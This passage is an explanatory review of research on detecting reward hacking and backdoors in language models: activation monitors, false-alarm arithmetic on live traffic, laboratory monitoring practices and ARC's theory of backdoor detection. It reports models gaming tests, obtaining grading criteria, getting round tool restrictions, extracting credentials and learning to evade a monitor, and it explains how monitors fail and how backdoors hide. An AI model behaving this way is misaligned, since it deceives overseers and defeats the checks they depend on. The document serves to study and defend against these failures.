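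Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor using only the original model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 imitations of a model reasoning about a problem and answering it. In 534 of these, the imitated model used one of the exploits, in 247 it considered an exploit but rejected it, and in 254 it solved the problem without mentioning one. They included the rejections so that the monitor wouldn't treat every mention of an exploit as a hack. The researchers then recorded the original model's activations at the eleventh layer as it read the texts, so the model didn't have to do any hacking itself.

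### The learned state and the behaviour score

The monitor is based on Representational Effective Theory (RET), which the same researchers introduced earlier. RET compresses the model's activations into a short vector that should contain enough information to predict its own next value. The name comes from physics, where an effective theory describes a system through a few large-scale quantities. For example, physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule.

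An encoder, which is a single transformer layer, reads the activations from the start of the text up to token t and produces a vector zₜ of 128 numbers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call this the macrostate. A second, smaller network T takes zₜ and predicts the next macrostate. Training minimises the average error of this prediction:

prediction loss = mean over t of ‖T(zₜ) − z̄ₜ₊₁‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. The target z̄ₜ₊₁ comes from a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the original's. The slow update helps prevent the encoder and target from changing together until every text gets the same vector, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

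The prediction loss needs no labels, but nothing in it singles out hacking. To get a monitor, the researchers use the first of the 128 numbers, here called uₜ, as a behaviour score:

sₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−uₜ))

If uₜ is 0 the score is 0.5, and if it is 2 the score is 0.88. Each labelled token has a y of 1 if it belongs to a passage that adopts, develops or carries out an exploit, and 0 otherwise. The full training loss is

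prediction loss − 0.1 × mean of [y log sₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − sₜ)]

The second part pushes the score towards 1 on hacking passages and towards 0 elsewhere. The other 127 numbers have no assigned meaning. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and applied it to the activations of the model that had learned to hack.

### Results on the updated model

The test set contained 553 answers from the updated model, 278 hacked and 275 honest. The frozen monitor had an AUROC of 0.995 on individual tokens. In one example, the score stayed low through most of the mathematical reasoning and rose when the model settled on returning an object that is equal to everything.

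That AUROC excludes some of the hardest tokens: those in passages where the model only considers an exploit, in suspicious passages of honest answers, and in a margin around each hack. It therefore measures how well the monitor separates clear cases.

The test on whole answers counts every token, and the monitor flags an answer if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. It flagged all 278 hacked answers and 14 of the 275 honest ones, a false positive rate of 5.1%. Ustaomeroglu and Qu say they chose this rule after looking at the updated model's outputs, so it was partly fitted to the test. The AUROC for whole answers was 0.997 and doesn't depend on the 0.7 threshold, which suggests that the choice made little difference to the ranking. But the false positive rate may still be lower than a developer would get by choosing the rule in advance.

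The labels for whole answers came from fixed search patterns that check only the final answer, and an LLM judge found passages about hacking in ten of the 14 false positives. In one, the model settled on the equality trick but ran out of space before writing any code. Another contained code to alter the test report, which the patterns apparently missed. In several, the model discussed an exploit and then rejected it, so the monitor had not fully learned the distinction that the 247 texts were meant to teach. In the other four false positives, the model considered cruder shortcuts, such as "maybe hack: return -1 always?"

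A reviewer would probably want to see some of these 14 answers. But the comparison also shows how openly this model hacked. Its reasoning often named the exploit, and the judge labelled the passages by reading the text, so a small text classifier might have worked too. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared RET only with other monitors of activations. Detecting a hack that the reasoning conceals would be a harder test. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes a method for this that doesn't use activations. It cuts the reasoning short at several points and measures how early the reasoning is enough to earn the reward.

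To test whether building the monitor in advance made it less accurate, the researchers trained three others using the updated model's answers, its activations, or both. All four monitors caught every hacked answer, with similar numbers of false positives. Neither the synthetic text nor the older model noticeably reduced accuracy here, though the test covered only one small update and one training run of each monitor.

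### Comparison with simpler probes

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a linear probe and a difference-of-means score, the method Anthropic used on its sleeper agents, on the same synthetic texts and activations. RET did better than both at finding hacking tokens and at sorting whole answers. The whole-answer comparison somewhat favours RET, because its threshold came from the updated model's outputs, while the thresholds for the other two came from the synthetic text.

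It also isn't clear which part of RET helps. The two simple methods use one token's activations at a time, while RET's encoder can use everything before that token. For example, "return it" means something different after a paragraph about the equality trick than after one about sorting. The encoder also has roughly 100 million weights, compared with about 2,900 for the probe. Training an encoder of the same size only on the labels, without the prediction loss, would show whether predicting the next state helps.

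The advantage shrank when the researchers used the monitors to influence the model. In one experiment, they adjusted the model's activations to lower the monitor's score whenever it rose above 0.5. On 64 problems, RET reduced the share of hacked answers from 37.5% to zero. All 12 solutions that had passed the tests honestly before still did, and two more now passed honestly, although more answers were unfinished. The linear probe did equally well at the same strength, and RET was better only at stronger settings.

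### Training without behaviour labels

A separate version of RET comes closer to anomaly detection. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained its encoder on the same synthetic texts using only the prediction loss, with no labels showing which passages were hacks. They then ran it on the updated model's answers, grouped the macrostates from one part of those answers into 64 clusters by direction, and merged neighbouring clusters into 12 groups. Another language model read sample passages, also without labels, and named the groups.

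Two of the groups contained mostly hacking tokens. In the 553 test answers, they held 93.3% of all the tokens labelled as hacking, and 72% of their labelled tokens were hacking, compared with 8.4% in the test answers overall. The encoder had therefore learned much of the distinction without behaviour labels. With those labels added to the training, these figures were 98.5% and 81.1%.

To study timing, the researchers measured how close each macrostate lay to the hacking clusters relative to the others:

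a = (highest cosine similarity to a hacking cluster) − (highest cosine similarity to any other cluster)

They lined up the 278 hacked answers at the first token labelled as hacking and averaged *a* at each position before and after it. The average began to rise before that token. It still did when they used only the 205 answers with at least 400 tokens before the label, so short answers entering the average partway didn't cause the rise.

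This doesn't necessarily mean that the activations revealed the hack before the text did. The first label marks where the model commits to an exploit. Models often discuss an exploit before that point, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu say the earlier positions can already contain such discussion. An operator also can't learn from the average how often an honest answer drifts in the same direction and then turns back. One of the two groups includes harmless concerns about output format as well as plans to fool the tests.

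This seems to be the closest anyone has come to detecting reward hacking during generation without supervision, but the method still needed three kinds of help. About half of the synthetic texts were hacks, so the encoder had many examples to learn from even without labels. The clusters came from answers by a model that was already hacking. The researchers also used labels to decide which clusters counted as hacking.

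The researchers didn't test this version as a monitor, and it might make too many errors to work as one. Based on the published figures, about 3.3% of ordinary tokens fell into the two hacking groups. The test answers contain about 1,500 ordinary tokens each, so an average of about 50 per answer would be misclassified. A rule that flags any answer with at least 20 tokens in the hacking groups could therefore flag many honest answers.

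A true anomaly detector could use the same encoder, trained only on honest solutions. The anomaly score could be the prediction error or the Mahalanobis distance of the macrostate. The macrostate has only 128 numbers, so a few thousand tokens would give a usable covariance. However, an unfamiliar programming problem might raise both scores as much as a hack does. Testing this would take little extra work because the answers and labels already exist.

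### Exploits that the designers expected

The supervised monitor needed no examples of the model hacking, but people had to know the hacks in advance to build it. Claude wrote the monitor's synthetic examples from a prompt that listed the three exploits. The updated model received the same list, so its reasoning used much the same vocabulary as the synthetic texts, including names such as "always equal hack". The researchers who designed Claude's instructions had also read answers by the updated model, though they didn't show Claude any.

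A fourth exploit that the model discovered itself, and that the prompt didn't name, would be much harder to detect. The steering experiment gives some idea of what might happen. At a stronger setting than the one that first brought the three exploits to zero, one answer counted the tests' calls and returned a prepared string for each, regardless of the input. It passed every test the researchers ran. Their search patterns found no exploit, and the monitor had not been trained to detect this one.

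By contrast, Haselhorst and colleagues' audit of the OLMo model needed no list of exploits, but it couldn't distinguish cheating from ordinary graded coding.

### After the model changes again

RET kept working through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, which looks even better compared with how other monitors have performed. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models to recognise four kinds of prompt, such as harmful requests or text containing personal data, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through twelve kinds of update.

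Storing the weights at lower precision did little damage, with only 1.9% of the tested probes losing 0.05 or more in AUROC. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights, 43% lost that much, and about one in seven ended up below 0.70. Probes for personal data degraded most. The update in the RET experiment also used LoRA, so its success was not guaranteed.

In most of these cases, the new activations still contained the information. When Duan retrained a sample of the failed probes on them, the probes typically recovered 98% of what they had lost. Another repair needs no labels. The developer runs the same ordinary prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A that turns new activations into old ones, and gives the original probe A·h′ instead of the new activations h′. This fixed all 111 damaged probes in the test, although a probe only had to regain half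 of its loss or rise above 0.70 to count as fixed. The developer has to keep the old model, or at least its activations on those prompts.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a failure that AUROC would not have shown. They retrained the original GPT-OSS-20B for 720 steps, using the monitor's score in training. In some runs, they lowered the reward for tokens the monitor flagged. Hacking stayed near zero, and the frozen monitor still flagged nearly all of the 278 hacked answers when they ran those answers through the new model.

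Other runs added the score directly to the training loss, so training could adjust the model's activations to lower it. Hacking came back in all three runs with the standard RET monitor. By the end, the monitor raised no alarm on any of the old hacked answers, yet its token AUROC was still above 0.99 because the hacking tokens still scored higher than the others. Too few of them reached the old threshold to trigger an alarm. A developer who checked only the AUROC after this update would not have noticed that the monitor no longer flagged these answers.

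## What happens when such a monitor runs on real traffic?

About half of the test answers in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment were hacks. Failures are probably much rarer on real traffic, so even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones.

### A thousand hacks in a million transcripts

Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a day, and one in 1,000 contains a hack. The company uses a detector that catches 83% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5%, like the encoder that Belenky and colleagues trained. It flags 830 of the 1,000 hacks, but also 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless transcripts. Only 1.6% of the alarms are real. At five minutes per transcript, reading one day's alarms would take more than 4,200 hours, a full day's work for over 500 people.

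In general, if p is the share of transcripts that contain a hack, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

When hacks are rare, the false positive rate (F) matters far more than the share of hacks caught (T). A detector that caught every hack at the same false positive rate would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.6% to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, a sixtieth of its current level. Few published experiments are large enough to show whether a detector achieves a rate that low. The encoder's main test had 690 transcripts, so even one false alarm would have meant a rate above 0.14%.

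The same detector would be much more useful where hacks are common. If one in ten transcripts contained a hack, as can happen during training, 65% of its alarms would be real.

Serious misbehaviour by deployed models seems to be rarer than one in 1,000. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the model 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated each result for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. It rated 34 of them, about one in 1,600, at 3 or higher, which covers actions such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. The flagged results are not confirmed cases, and in 9.6% of the runs Astra's reasoning described the task as a possible test, so the rate on live tasks could be different. Anthropic reported certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions for its Mythos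 5.1 model. If one in 10,000 cases were misbehaviour, only 0.17% of the example detector's alarms would be real.

A sleeper agent might not misbehave on most days, and on those days every alarm is false, however good the detector is. OpenAI has seen something similar with severity 4, the rating it reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Its monitor has only ever given this rating by mistake or in synthetic tests.

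A model might also deliberately misbehave so rarely that tests before release are unlikely to catch it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of whether the model could take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, it did so 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to generate randomness, twice when the prompt contained a random ID, and never in three other settings. At least in April 2026, Anthropic's strongest model was bad at hitting a low target rate without help.

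The company in the example would also find it hard to learn how many hacks its detector misses. The 170 missed hacks are spread over 949,220 unflagged transcripts, about one in 5,600. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have only a 16% chance of finding at least one hack. The company could more easily plant known hacks in the traffic and count how many the detector flags, but this would measure the detector's performance only on known kinds of hack.

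### A second check on flagged transcripts

A cheap detector can select which transcripts to send to a more expensive one. At about one cent per judgement, an LLM judge would cost about $10,000 a day for all one million transcripts in the example, but only about $500 for the flagged ones. By Belenky and colleagues' estimate, running the encoder on the full million would cost about a dollar in electricity. The drawback is that the 170 hacks the encoder missed never reach the judge.

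The judge's usefulness depends on its false positive rate on transcripts the encoder has already flagged. Belenky and colleagues found that their judge caught 71% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5% across their test data. If its mistakes were unrelated to the encoder's, it would confirm about 589 of the 830 hacks and wrongly confirm about 2,500 harmless transcripts, so 19% of the final alarms would be real.

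However, the mistakes are probably related if both stages read the same signal. Suppose an honest agent writes that it wants to see how the tests work before it starts. If that sentence raises the encoder's score, it will probably make the judge more suspicious too. The flagged transcripts will contain many such sentences, so the judge will make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic:

| Judge's false positive rate on flagged transcripts | Hacks confirmed | Harmless transcripts confirmed | Share of final alarms that are real |
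|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated mistakes) | 589 | 2,498 | 19% |
| 20% | 589 | 9,990 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 589 | 24,975 | 2.3% |

Two stages that rely on the same evidence will also agree on more of the real hacks, but even if the judge confirmed all 830, the share of alarms in the last row that are real would rise only to 3.2%.

The encoder and the judge both did worse without the agent's written reasoning, so their mistakes probably overlap. A second stage that reads only the commands and results, or a program that runs the agent's code on fresh tests, should make mistakes that overlap less with the encoder's. To guard against biological misuse, OpenAI similarly trains the model to refuse dangerous requests separately from training its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards", according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

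Google DeepMind has published some evidence that combining a probe with a language model can work better than using either alone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls between the two.

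When the system passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, which couldn't happen if the two always made the same mistakes. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the accuracy gain is much less certain than the savings.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the share of attacks missed. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms.

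### Anthropic's monitoring during training

The most detailed public account of a laboratory monitoring activations on a large scale is in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and it covers training transcripts, not live traffic. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. An automated process used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. The researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts.

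Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. For each transcript, it recorded each feature's highest activation and flagged the transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

Each feature would therefore flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the calibration set, even if nothing was wrong. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag. Anthropic used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into clusters and to remove those where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. People then reviewed the most concerning clusters.

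Anthropic describes three of the episodes that this process found:

- A "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched the file system for information about how its task would be scored. It eventually found the grading criteria.
- The model decided that it couldn't complete a web browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security became active.
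- A bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame became active as it considered this.

In the third case, the model's solution was valid, so a check of the final result might not have flagged it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring a restriction, while its activations represented this as wrong, could encourage worse behaviour elsewhere.

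The process falls between an anomaly detector and a probe. Its threshold comes from a calibration set and requires no examples of failures, but someone has to choose the concepts in advance, so it would miss a hack that doesn't strongly activate any of the chosen features. Anthropic's account gives no error rates, so the three episodes show that the process can find real problems but not how many it misses. Anthropic used some of the findings to fix problems in training, but never trained the model directly on the feature activations.

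The company also studied activations from real work by its own staff in Claude Code, its coding agent. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model began inspecting that program and grew stronger as the model scanned the memory. But the researchers chose sessions in which they already knew the model had done something destructive or overeager, so the result doesn't show how often the feature is active in harmless sessions.

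For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used internal readings to examine transcripts from its automated safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how clearly an internal state influenced what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested was rated 6 or higher. This method also looks for named states, and it covers tests rather than live traffic.

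### Live traffic at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI began using activation classifiers on live traffic with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The classifiers detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If a classifier raises an alarm, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm at the first stage only delays the answer briefly, so the classifier can be fairly sensitive.

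The whole misuse monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases on examples that OpenAI chose to be difficult. OpenAI didn't give a false positive rate with these figures, so we can't use them to work out how many of the alarms on live traffic are real.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, still has activation classifiers for misuse. OpenAI also added a monitor for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, which is closer to the problem of sleeper agents and reward hacking. This monitor works on text rather than activations. It checks the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, such as transferring sensitive data. It covers tool use in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI's main API for agents.

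OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all this traffic takes significant compute. OpenAI evidently accepted this to avoid the misses that a low-compute first stage would introduce. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can still happen before the monitor intervenes. Some customers send each request separately, with nothing to link it to earlier ones. OpenAI checks these requests but can't assemble them into a complete transcript or automatically pause the conversation.

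OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour, and says it is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't yet rely on activations to catch misaligned behaviour in live use.

False alarms from these systems affect customers directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The longer a task runs, the more chances a monitor that checks repeatedly has to raise a false alarm. If each check had a false positive rate of 0.083% and the errors were independent, an agent checked 500 times would have a 34% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

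Anthropic uses a milder response to make false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's misuse safeguards trigger, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests that triggered the safeguards were harmless. A company could hardly afford to have people review that many sessions.

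Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind say their findings shaped the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Their experiments covered only users' prompts, not the model's answers.

| Company and model | What the monitor reads | Where | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Sparse-autoencoder features | Training | Concepts chosen in advance |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Internal readings, scored by a judge | Safety tests | Named internal states |
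| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Activations | Live traffic | Known kinds of misuse |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Text of reasoning, actions and conversation | Live traffic | Listed kinds of misaligned behaviour |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini | Activations | Live traffic | Known kinds of misuse |

None of these systems is strictly an anomaly detector, and none specifically targets sleeper agents. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has deployed an unsupervised detector for sleeper agents, though a company could be running one without having published about it.

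### Long prompts

Live traffic also includes inputs unlike those in the training data. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make these, they added large amounts of program code to short requests, some harmless and some harmful. Several probes that worked well on short prompts failed badly:

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
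|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over the whole prompt | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

With this many tokens, the usual weaknesses of averages and maximum scores become extreme. The last probe in the table is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

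score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a weight the probe computes from that token's activations. A single odd token now has less effect, unless its weight is much larger than its neighbours'. But a harmful passage of ten tokens can still produce a high score, however long the prompt is.

Training a probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much. The redesigned ten-token probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, and 42% of those that Gemini had disguised as part of a story. An operator should test a monitor separately on each kind of traffic instead of relying on one overall error rate.

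### New topics and languages

Changes in what users ask about can raise scores even if the model behaves as well as before. Feng and colleagues' monitor, for example, flagged 98.4% of safe conversations in Swahili. If 1% of a million daily transcripts were in a language that a monitor handled this badly, they would cause 9,840 false alarms a day.

The total number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of how much a model is hacking. In the example with a 5% false positive rate, doubling the number of hacks would add only about 780 alarms to the usual 50,780. A new language, a popular new product or the start of the school year could easily change the total by more than that. The operator can learn more by tracking the alarm rate separately for each language, customer and type of task. A sudden rise in one group is easier to investigate, and the operator can add some of that group's harmless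 transcripts to the trusted set.

Adding recent traffic without checking it would be risky. If one in 1,000 transcripts were a hack, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. An operator who wants a false positive rate of 0.01% might set the threshold at the highest score in the sample. With a good detector, that score probably belongs to a hack, and the monitor would then miss most other hacks. Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so having an LLM judge review the 100 highest-scoring transcripts would largely solve this problem and cost about a dollar.

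Privacy rules can make such reviews harder. OpenAI promises some customers that it won't retain their data, so it can't always give a detailed explanation when its monitor stops a conversation. An operator with similar commitments might be unable to keep flagged transcripts or use them to recalibrate the monitor.

### New versions of the model

Updating a model can change its activations even when the traffic stays the same. For this reason, OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. It published the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra only eight weeks apart, so it does this often. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor worked on an updated model without retraining, but many of the probes Duan tested did not.

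Recalibrating an anomaly detector means running the trusted prompts through the new model, recomputing the mean and covariance, and setting a new threshold on held-out examples. A probe may need retraining, and two probes trained on the same data can perform differently because training starts from random weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. This usually helped only slightly, and probe design mattered far more.

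A monitor that reads only text also needs checking after the monitored model is updated, because the new model may describe its work differently. If the new model explains less, the monitor could miss more hacks without raising more false alarms.

Recalibrating on the new model's transcripts could also put hacks into the trusted set if the update taught the model to take shortcuts on ordinary tasks. Before replacing the old trusted set, the operator should run the old and new models on the same prompts and have someone read the transcripts whose scores changed most.

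## Must a hidden behaviour look unusual at all?

Recalibrating a monitor helps only if misbehaviour differs from normal work. The best-known argument that it should, at least inside the model, comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory. Its founder, Paul Christiano, made the argument in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* in November 2022. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

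### The usual reason

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of a safe diamond either because the diamond will stay where it is or because someone will tamper with the cameras. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC describes a similar case from a real experiment, in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to grasp the ball.

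Christiano's proposal starts from cases where the diamond looks safe because it is safe. Researchers look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model keeps predicting a picture of a safe diamond. The explanation might roughly be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new prediction, the detector checks whether this explanation still holds. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the atoms are different.

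A real model would have many reasons for the same prediction. Suppose they occur separately, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and the researchers have checked the data well enough to be confident that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the cases. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if

Σ pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

The detector raises an alarm if any plausibly good set of reasons fails to explain the new case. Suppose four reasons account for 60%, 30%, 9.95% and 0.05% of the cases, and ε is 0.1%, so a set must cover 99.9% of them. The first three reasons cover 99.95%, so a new case that depends on the fourth raises an alarm. A set without the 9.95% reason would cover only 90.05%, so new cases that depend on that reason pass.

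### Why distance is only a stand-in

Nobody can build this detector yet, because nobody can explain a large network's behaviour in enough detail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that no one has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, researchers can't tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. That is too strong for known failures, which probes trained on labelled examples often catch, but it seems fair for unknown ones.

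Existing monitors measure distance instead. A Mahalanobis distance measures how rare a vector is among the trusted ones, not why the model gave its answer. A request in a new language can move the activations a long way even though the model answers it for the usual reason. The distance can also hardly change when the model answers for a completely different reason, if the shift is along only one direction out of 4,096. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the poor results of the plain activation difference to a similar problem, which is that its size doesn't distinguish one cause from another.

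EleutherAI also tried methods meant to follow the model's mechanism more closely. According to its *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, none consistently did better than methods that use only activations.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a narrower question that mathematics can settle. Given one particular input, can a defender tell whether it sets off a backdoor? They described this as a game about functions that turn a string of n bits into a 0 or a 1:

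1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function f from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of the inputs in D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

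The defender can read the function's full description and run it on samples from D. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance.

Defence is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on one input, use that input as the trigger, and treat either function as the original. The defender could then only guess which one had the backdoor.

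Seeing the input also helps the defender. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can find by inspecting the model alone. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that a monitor running during use has an easier task, because it only has to recognise the trigger when it appears.

### When detection is possible in principle

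If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on ε and on the class's *VC dimension* d. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For instance, straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't separate any four points in all 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

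max(½, 1 − c·d·ε)

where c stays between two fixed constants as d grows. The defender can therefore win nearly every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. It may seem odd that a rarer backdoor is easier to detect, but the defender's method explains why.

The defender runs the suspect function on a sample of inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. In a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, there is at most a 20% chance that the backdoor changes any of the answers. If it changes none, the defender is learning from the original function's answers, and a good learner then errs on a new random input with probability at most about 5dε. This bound also applies to the trigger, because the trigger is also chosen at random.

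With d at 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the sample has 200,000 inputs and the learner's error is at most 0.5%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote, which makes the 20% risk harmless. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably the trigger.

When ε is about 1/d or larger, the attacker can choose d inputs on which every combination of answers is possible and flip the answer to one of them, which produces a function just as ordinary as the original.

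Instead of learning a new function, the defender can also succeed by sampling functions close to the suspect one and checking their outputs. Functional attribution also samples nearby versions of a model, but the theorem doesn't cover that method.

### When detection is computationally infeasible

The learning method in this proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in *polynomial time*, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, an efficient defence also exists.

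For the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express essentially the same computations as neural networks, no polynomial-time defence does noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes an efficient way to scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits a scrambled one came from. The attacker takes a circuit whose answers look random, changes its answer only on the trigger, and scrambles the result. The new answer looks as random as the old one, and the scrambling hides the edit.

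Decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, are much easier to defend. If the input bits are random, only about one input in a billion follows a particular path of 30 questions. A backdoor that very few inputs trigger therefore requires a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. Random inputs seldom follow long paths in a tree of limited size, so the defender can count the questions and raise an alarm if there are too many.

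This is a real mechanistic anomaly detector, since it uses only information about how the function reached its answer. But Christiano and colleagues say they have no other examples of such defences, and none for neural networks.

### How far the theorem is from language models

The restriction to answers of 0 or 1 probably matters little, because one can read a model's output one bit at a time. The random trigger is much less realistic. A model that becomes deceptive in training might misbehave when it concludes that nobody is checking, so its trigger would depend on its own reasoning.

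The defender's method is also impractical. A neural network's VC dimension is comparable to its number of parameters, so for a model with 10 billion parameters, the method would work only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender would also have to train a replacement model several times.

ARC argues that deceptive behaviour would probably be that rare on the training data, because training would otherwise have corrected it, but that it could be much more common in deployment. A backdoor triggered by the year 2024 could affect most dated coding requests made that year, and the guarantee would not cover those requests. ARC also doubts that retraining would help against deception that arises on its own, since the retrained model could become deceptive in the same way.

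The negative result describes a worst case. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though trained networks are hard to understand even without it. A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and the training process. In the proof, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could find the trigger easily.

Neither result is about distances between activations, so the theorem can't tell an operator whether a Mahalanobis monitor will work.

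### Harmless behaviour that is new

If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples, then the first time the AI stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason. Christiano acknowledges that the detector might flag this just as it would flag tampering.

Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi (2025) expects that a robber using a slightly different drill would cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected that only much stranger events would. They couldn't settle the question without a working algorithm. Existing distance monitors are closer to what Matolcsi predicts, as the false alarms on safe Swahili conversations show.

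The practical reply, which Feng and colleagues also give, is to add harmless novelties to the trusted data, as they did with Swahili. This works for novelties that recur, but not when an answer is valuable because it is new. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a cure for cancer, where there are no earlier successes to compare against. Christiano replied that the patient may recover for a new reason, as long as the patient looks healthy on camera for the usual reason.

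To tell these apart, Christiano suggests using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops the robber, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there. If the robber fools both sensors, each reading is normal for a separate reason. Matolcsi doubts that this can work in general, partly because an AI defending the cameras against a robber could look like one tampering with them.

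### Reward hacking that has become normal

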